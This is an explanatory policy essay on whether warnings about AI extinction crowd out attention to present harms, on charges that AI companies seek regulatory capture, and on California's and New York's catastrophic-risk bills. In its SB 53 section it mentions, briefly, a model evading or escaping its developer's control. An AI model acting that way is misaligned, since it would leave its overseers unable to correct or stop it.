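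In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that such talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, so that other people's concerns go unheard. The editors also thought it suited technology companies.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) put more of the blame on headlines. They argue that people give extinction too much weight because it makes a good story, and so overlook problems such as biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*,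 Jecker adds that most people in the technology industry don't have to worry about a biased algorithm refusing them a job, a loan or parole. They may therefore not think to raise the problem.

Jecker and colleagues want people to consider existential risk together with present harms, AI's benefits, and other threats to humanity such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. Their examples, like Hanna and Bender's, show that serious harms exist, but neither group measured whether attention to those harms had fallen.

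*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how attention to existential risk might distract from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders have limited money. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so a subject can attract more attention just because it already has a lot.

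All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show which topics lose attention when extinction gets more. A newspaper that runs an extra story about runaway AI might drop one about biased software or one about a celebrity's divorce. Someone who gets interested in AI because of extinction risk may also go on to read about bias. The effect could easily differ between the public, the press, funders and legislatures, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

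### How much evidence a warning needs

Some of the disagreement is about whether the warnings deserve attention at all. The *Nature* editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with "serious discussion about actual risks". In a reply, Price argues that the editors misjudged the burden of proof.

Price borrows a comparison between emergency departments and criminal courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out not to be real, because missing a real one could kill someone. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than heeding a false alarm, so Price thinks anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs very strong evidence, which the editors could not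 have had.

But this doesn't settle how much attention extinction should get. An emergency department that admits everyone with chest pain may have no bed left for someone with a broken hip. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason for people who study short-term risks to work with those who study long-term ones. Regulation has to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit what governments can do later.

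### Do people worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on public concern in their three experiments. They took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or no headlines. They registered all their hypotheses in advance.

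In the first study, in February 2024, researchers asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various harms. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they used separate questions to ask 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each harm was within ten years and what its impact would be if it happened. In the third study, in June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

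The table shows how reading existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading no headlines. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
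| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the three studies tested 69 hypotheses. With the usual 5% threshold, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The only possible sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which had a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the effect is real, it would be easy to explain, since a biased hiring system may seem like a small problem to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. It would also be large enough to matter, at about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 6% to 7% for the rise in perceived existential danger on its own scale.

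But the fall did not recur in Study 3, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points. Study 3 included no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, so a small effect among British readers is still possible. Chance is the simpler explanation for the earlier fall, though.

There is about as much evidence that existential warnings increase concern about present harms as that they reduce it. In Study 1, existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because the headlines made AI seem more powerful or more dangerous in general. In Study 3, this effect was smaller and no longer significant. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but only weak evidence that they make people care more.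 Hoes gave a fair summary to the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Separate ratings are limited because they don't make people choose between harms. Someone can rate extinction and bias nine out of ten each and still want the government to spend all its time on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, and measured support for AI policies and for a petition, but their conclusion about distraction is based on the separate ratings.

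The ratings may also be a crude measure of how bad people think a harm would be. On average, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, though few of them can have thought that human extinction would be no worse than misinformation. Many may have given a high number to anything that sounded bad, and ratings given that way would probably not show a shift in their priorities.

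The participants also read their headlines only once. Months of coverage could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it. The comparison with people who saw no headlines measures the effect of adding warnings about extinction. But in a newspaper, those warnings may replace stories about present harms, and readers who don't hear about those harms can't worry about them.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence from outside an experiment, a 2023 analysis of Google searches by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. He found that searches related to AI ethics and present harms mostly grew or held steady after extinction became a major news story that spring.

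Grunewald also estimated how interest in one subject affected interest in others. More searching for existential risk was associated with slightly less searching for copyright and "AI ethics", but with more searching for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other subjects showed no clear effect. These estimates are weak evidence, because a big news story about AI could make people search for several of these things at once.

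### Did extinction take over the news?

News coverage of AI became more alarming after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using at least one kind of language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Language about warnings became up to three times as common.

Much of this language was vague, with more articles mentioning "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. This might be a problem for regulation of any kind, since a reader worried about an unspecified danger doesn't know which law to ask for. But it doesn't show that extinction had replaced bias or misinformation in the coverage.

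Existential risk has received a fairly small share of news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared AI news in six regions. In Europe, 52.2% of articles mentioned risks to society and 34.3% mentioned legal risks or risks to people's rights, but only 9% mentioned existential risks. Europe and the Middle East had the highest shares of articles mentioning existential risks. The percentages for all the kinds of risk add up to more than 100, so some articles covered several kinds, and an article that mentioned extinction may also have discussed present harms.

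Journalists also seem to pay more attention to everyday harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with academic papers on AI risk and found that misinformation ranked only seventh in the papers but was more prominent in the news. If extinction dominated news coverage, journalists would probably have covered everyday harms less than researchers did.

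These figures don't fully address Jecker's complaint about headlines, because an article count gives a front-page story about the end of humanity the same weight as a short item on an inside page. Hoes and Gilardi, citing earlier research on British headlines about ChatGPT, say that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. Stories about extinction could therefore make up a small share of articles but get a much larger share of readers' attention.

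The figures also don't show what coverage would have been without the warnings. The number of articles about AI grew enormously after ChatGPT, so the number of stories about bias could have risen even if their share of the total fell. To look for crowding out, a researcher could follow the same newspapers week by week and check whether they ran fewer stories about present harms just after the extinction statement of May 2023.

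### Researchers and their funders

Most AI researchers do not name existential risk as their biggest worry either. University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

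The 3% is a little misleading, because Karanam's team counted some closely related worries separately. Another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, 2% named very advanced systems, and 1% feared that people would lose their agency to AI. Adding these to the 3% gives about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. Bias and privacy each accounted for 4% to 5%. So researchers as a group are preoccupied with neither extinction nor algorithmic bias.

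Researchers don't always work on what worries them most, partly because they need funding. Grunewald looked at grants from two large American foundations that support work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, or $550,000 a year. Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on work of this kind.

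These grants make it unlikely that the warnings caused an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before extinction was in the news. Grants from 2023 also can't show whether donors changed their priorities in later years. And because interest in AI was growing so fast, groups working on present harms might have received even more money if extinction had got less attention.

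Money for existential risk may instead come at the expense of causes unrelated to AI. Much of it comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available and has also supported work on global poverty. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan on where the movement's logic leads: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" They also report that William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, accepts that concern for the far future can mean spending less on today's poor.

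A donor of this kind who stopped worrying about AI would probably fund work on malaria or pandemics before audits of hiring software. People who would have received malaria nets might therefore lose a great deal from the donor's focus on AI. But campaigners against biased AI would gain little from persuading such donors that extinction is unlikely, unless they also persuaded them that bias is a better cause than malaria.

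### Legislative time

Crowding out would damage regulation most in legislatures, which have little time for debate and few staff who understand AI. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of it there. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in the same year he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. If warnings about the future had drawn politicians' attention away from present harms, he would more likely have signed the catastrophic risk bill and vetoed the ones on deepfakes.

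Britain's international AI safety summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk were related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is reasonable as long as national governments deal with the other problems. But civil servants also learn from a summit what their leaders care about, and the ambitious ones may choose to work on that.

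The number of laws on present harms can't rule out a crowding-out effect either, because a legislature that passes ten such laws in a year might have passed twelve if nobody had raised extinction. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, according to the September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. The review treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions, because experiments on individuals cannot settle them.

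Some measures against the two kinds of harm also conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. This might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also protect large companies from competition and make it harder for outsiders to examine how models work. A legislature that adopts the restriction because it fears extinction may therefore make bias and monopoly harder to deal with, even if it has time to address both kinds of harm.

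Swoboda and colleagues accept that such tradeoffs exist. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, but that could do little to stop a superintelligent system from pursuing the wrong goal. If the regulator has enough inspectors to enforce only one set of rules, someone has to decide which harm matters more.

Other measures, such as mandatory testing and incident reports, can help with both present harms and existential risk. Brauner and Chan also argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

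Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University and a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, now holds a similar view. He co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which expressed doubt that extinction from AI was as pressing as nuclear war or climate change. It said that if industry leaders believed their systems might soon kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

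When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out in 2025, Narayanan wrote that the distraction argument had been wrong about both policy and individuals, and reported having changed position more than a year earlier. Narayanan thought that safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

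That is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and an executive order may be an unusually favourable case. Warnings about extinction can help get AI onto a president's agenda, and officials can then add sections on fraud or discrimination without needing a vote. A legislature may have time for only one major AI bill in a session, and each section added to it can lose votes. Campaigners who want the bill to address extinction could then compete directly with those who want it to address bias.

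## Does the argument favour the companies that make it?

A company that helps write an AI bill may want something different from both people who fear extinction and people who fear bias. Some AI company leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and critics have accused them of warning about catastrophe to get rules that would hold back smaller competitors.

The usual name for this is regulatory capture. Some economists use the term for any process by which special interests affect what the state does, a definition that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes. Critics of AI companies usually use it more narrowly to mean that the regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

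### From fear to a barrier

The suspected process starts when officials who fear AI but know little about it ask for advice from people who know more, many of whom work for the largest AI companies. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption. An engineer may sincerely recommend the safety tests their company already runs, and an official with no other adviser may write them into law.

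Much of the cost of complying with such a law is about the same for large and small developers. Suppose a law requires every developer to hold a licence, and the tests, audits and lawyers cost each developer $20 million a year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the law (10% of revenue) | $2 billion | $4 million |
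| Cost of complying | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 50% |
| Profit after the law | $1.98 billion | −$16 million |

The small developer would have to close, sell itself or stop making the kind of model that needs a licence. The large developer loses money too, at least at first. With the same 10% profit margin, it would need $200 million in extra sales to make up the cost, and that equals the combined revenue of five small developers. The large developer therefore profits from the law only if the law drives out enough rivals and their customers don't go to another large company.

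Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download, could shut out competitors even if complying cost nothing. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down its models would therefore effectively ban open release, and companies that charge for access to their models would no longer have to compete with free ones.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and people who profit from a regulation can both support it. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, and the two groups never had to cooperate.

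Marc Andreessen applied this "bootleggers and Baptists" account to AI in June 2023. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers as executives who would profit if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually get the law they want. But the account also fits the opponents of regulation. Some people oppose licences because they believe in open science, while investors in AI start-ups, including Andreessen, could make more money if licences were not required.

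### Warnings as advertising

Critics suspect that companies benefit in a second way, even if no law passes, because warning about a product's enormous power also advertises it. If a company says its model might help someone take down a power grid, an investor may conclude that the model can also do a lot of profitable work.

It is hard to tell a warning from an advertisement by its content. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. That was important information for governments, but it could also persuade a bank's security team to buy the model.

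Warnings can be bad for business too. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for turning the public against AI and so encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the cause was mainly a lack of trust, and that companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. The same warning could both help and hurt a company, because investors and people who live near a data centre may react to it differently. To judge the overall effect on companies, a researcher would need to compare how warnings affect sales and investment with how much local opposition and regulation they lead to.

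### Licences in 2023, Anthropic in 2025

The charge that the argument favours AI companies became prominent after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license companies to build AI above a certain level of capability, and take the licence away if they broke safety rules. He also said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers.

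Many open-source developers did not believe him. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was giving its models away and a licensing requirement could have stopped it.

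Altman later changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. By then, DeepSeek had shown that an open-weight model could compete with OpenAI's, so a company looking for protection had more reason than before to want licences. His reversal is therefore some evidence against the theory that he proposed licences to keep out rivals. He may have decided that OpenAI would lose more from waiting for approval than it would gain from having fewer competitors.

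The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

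Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That answers only part of the charge, because a law could harm start-ups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic, even if it didn't affect the customers that build apps on Anthropic's models.

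Critics on the left have a different worry. They want AI regulated, but they don't want the companies to write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Many specialists share this concern. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

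Sacks would therefore expect Anthropic to push for strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford, while the critics on the left would expect it to push for rules that cost it very little.

### Which companies backed which bills

Most large AI companies have fought the strict bills that were said to protect them from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, as did many start-up investors. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

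Amodei later said that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its detailed tests might quickly have gone out of date. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes him as saying the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". He was speaking in support of SB 53, a milder bill that California passed in 2025. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, opposed SB 53, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

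Anthropic has since also broken with other large companies over a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to check their models for catastrophic risks (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Meanwhile, OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen's investment firm were paying for election campaigns against state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

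This record counts against Sacks's theory as an account of the whole industry, because companies that expected to profit from strict rules would be unlikely to spend so much money trying to stop them. The record fits the left's version better, since a company that opposes strict state laws may still welcome a weak federal law that overrides them.

Anthropic could still be an exception, and it does have a commercial reason to support such laws. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that the law would create a "level playing field", and that without it competing companies might cut back their safety work. Anthropic already published safety plans, so a law that made its rivals do the same would require little extra work from it and remove a disadvantage. But those rivals were mostly other large companies. xAI, for example, has met California's requirements with a very basic document, as Bullock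 (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something*. A stricter law would burden xAI more than Anthropic, and would hardly affect a start-up with 20 employees.

### Who has to comply

Exemptions for small developers weaken the case that these laws protect large ones. Amodei says that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Smaller companies that train models above a very high computing threshold still have to publish some information and report serious incidents, but very few small companies can afford to train a model that size.

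Anthropic's proposed thresholds have also become more generous to small companies. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* gives around $100 million in revenue as one possible cut-off. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists four companies that would certainly be covered, including Anthropic, and Meta as a possible fifth. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on catastrophic risk, also sets duties according to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

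With a $500 million exemption, the small developer in the invented example would pay nothing and gain a slight advantage over the large one. A developer that had just passed the threshold would do worst, paying 4% of its revenue, 40 times the large developer's share. That might discourage a growing company, but it probably wouldn't put it out of business.

The exemptions help open-weight developers less. Quartz (2026) reports that in July Amodei called for compulsory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. Open-weight models will have more trouble passing if the tests include whether a developer can stop dangerous use after release. Anthropic also admits that the threshold may eventually have to be based on capability instead of computing power, because dangerous models may become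 cheaper to train. The rules could then cover a small developer with a very capable model.

Amodei also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. He argued that distillation lets China get around American controls on chips. Restrictions would also protect Anthropic from companies that copy its models cheaply. They are a better example of the overlap between safety and profit than SB 53 is, because a small competitor has more to lose from restrictions on distillation than from that law.

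### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is unusually good evidence of what the company would accept, because Anthropic had not written it for the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It was also weaker in several ways than the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier.

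The table compares both documents with what Bullock, an AI safety researcher at LawAI, wanted from a federal law. Bullock was writing in July about an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's June framework | Leaked draft | What Bullock wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Explore licensing, rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves | A federal agency licenses evaluators and can revoke their licences |
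| Dangerous models | Several options, including agency orders and lawsuits | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court to block a model | Clear powers to act when a company's precautions are inadequate |
| State laws | Override them only if the federal law is very strong, and only narrowly | Override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Override only those that equivalent federal rules replace |
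| Later changes | An agency reviews each year which developers are covered | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | An agency can write detailed rules |

The weak rules for evaluators matter because AI companies would pay the evaluators. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible, unless the government sets minimum standards. Anthropic had warned about the same problem in June, when it suggested assigning evaluators at random to stop companies from shopping around.

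Blocking a model would also be hard. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would then have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

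Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended parts of the draft in a response that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, that its risk thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power to halt models. He also said that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

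Anthropic recently had reason to fear abuse. In June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock thinks the government should have a proper legal process for such decisions. But Mowshowitz argues that in an emergency the government must be able to take a model down first and go to court afterwards, because a mistake with a frontier model could be irreversible.

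The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory, because cheap audits by an evaluator of the company's choice would not keep many rivals out. The draft supports the critics on the left much more, since a company that calls for strong rules in public was privately offering Congress weaker ones. But Hashim credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including security and the risks of AI that automates AI research. And a company trying to get a bill through a divided Congress might offer a compromise even if it sincerely wanted stronger rules.

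### Motive, effect and merit

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often combine three claims: that the companies warn about extinction for commercial reasons, that the resulting rules reduce competition, and that the rules are bad. Each can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Good evidence of a commercial motive would include internal documents, or a company giving up its safety position when it became expensive. The leaked bill is some evidence of this kind about Anthropic. On the other side, Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can hardly have invented the fear to protect a company that did not yet exist, though he may have found it useful later.

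Executives' motives don't explain why people outside the companies, such as Hinton and Bengio, give the same warning. In October 2026 Bengio advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. The treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants would shut down much of those companies' business. Some campaigners have financial ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. But the institute wants to ban superintelligence, which would probably reduce the value of his shares.

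To show that a rule reduces competition, a researcher would need to know which developers it covers and what each pays to comply. They could then check whether fewer new developers appeared after the rule took effect than in similar places without it. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so such effects have had little time to appear. For now, the exemptions make a large effect on small developers unlikely, except perhaps on those that release powerful open-weight models.

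A rule that reduces competition may still be worth having. Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family businesses do, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. A company can also profit from a good rule. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, backed international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. The ozone layer is recovering because of those limits.

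To show that a rule is bad, its critics have to compare the harm it prevents with its drawbacks, including any lost competition. Bullock's objection to company-paid audits without standards is an argument of this kind, and it would be just as strong if a charity had proposed the audits.

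## What became of the bills that rested on catastrophic risk?

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed bills on catastrophic AI risk. California's governor vetoed the first one, and the later bills in California and New York became law only after their sponsors agreed to drop the strongest requirements. The bills define a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, with thresholds far below human extinction.

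### The veto in California

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar severity.

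Developers would have had to write a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training began, they would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" (the bill's phrase, quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*).

SB 1047 had close ties to the extinction argument. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that published the 2023 statement on extinction. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and lobby for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis of the bill with an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wanted companies to be more open about AI's dangers. The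 letter lists human extinction among those dangers. The committee described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

Wiener himself made a more modest case for the bill, presenting it as a way to hold the largest companies to their earlier promises to governments to test their models for severe dangers.

Opponents warned that developers of open models could not control what other people did with them. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, also made the distraction argument, writing to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The bill's association with extinction therefore gave opponents another argument against it, though it did not stop the state senate from passing an early version by 32 votes to 1.

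Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size instead of their use. A large model doing something trivial would face strict standards, while a small specialised model that was just as dangerous might escape them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

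Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that he approved 17 AI laws in 30 days, mainly on deepfakes and digital copies of people. That contrast is some evidence that arguing from present harms works better, but most of those laws also required much less of AI developers.

### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend rules for the most capable models. One of its leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its advice. Newsom signed the bill that September.

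| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable, and the developer must be able to shut the model down | The developer publishes how it assesses and reduces the risk |
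| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that causes harm | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a first fine for the cheapest covered model could have reached about $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

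The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists further cuts that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. They also allowed companies to keep some risk assessments of internal-use models from the public, with state officials getting confidential summaries instead. This last change matters to people who fear loss of control, because a model could escape its developer before any customer uses it.

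Legislators made one change in the other direction, lowering the threshold to 50 people. An earlier committee analysis gives it as 100 deaths, so the final law covers smaller disasters.

The stated reason for the bill hardly changed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes a finding in the law about the dangers of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, if the resulting harm is severe enough.

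The new bill also kept the threshold based on computing power, although that had been Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. This suggests that the lighter duties mattered more to him than the threshold did, and that he did not veto the first bill because its supporters argued from catastrophe. But other things had changed too. The new bill followed his own experts' advice and had Anthropic's support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, and the Secure AI Project had become one.

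Trade groups opposed SB 53 even in this form, arguing that separate state rules would burden companies and that Congress should set a national standard. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

People who worry about catastrophic risk were only partly satisfied. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that SB 53 would make California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk, but called the bill a weaker sequel. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that nobody routinely checks whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

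### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process in a single year. Legislators passed it in June 2025, with only one vote against in the state senate. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

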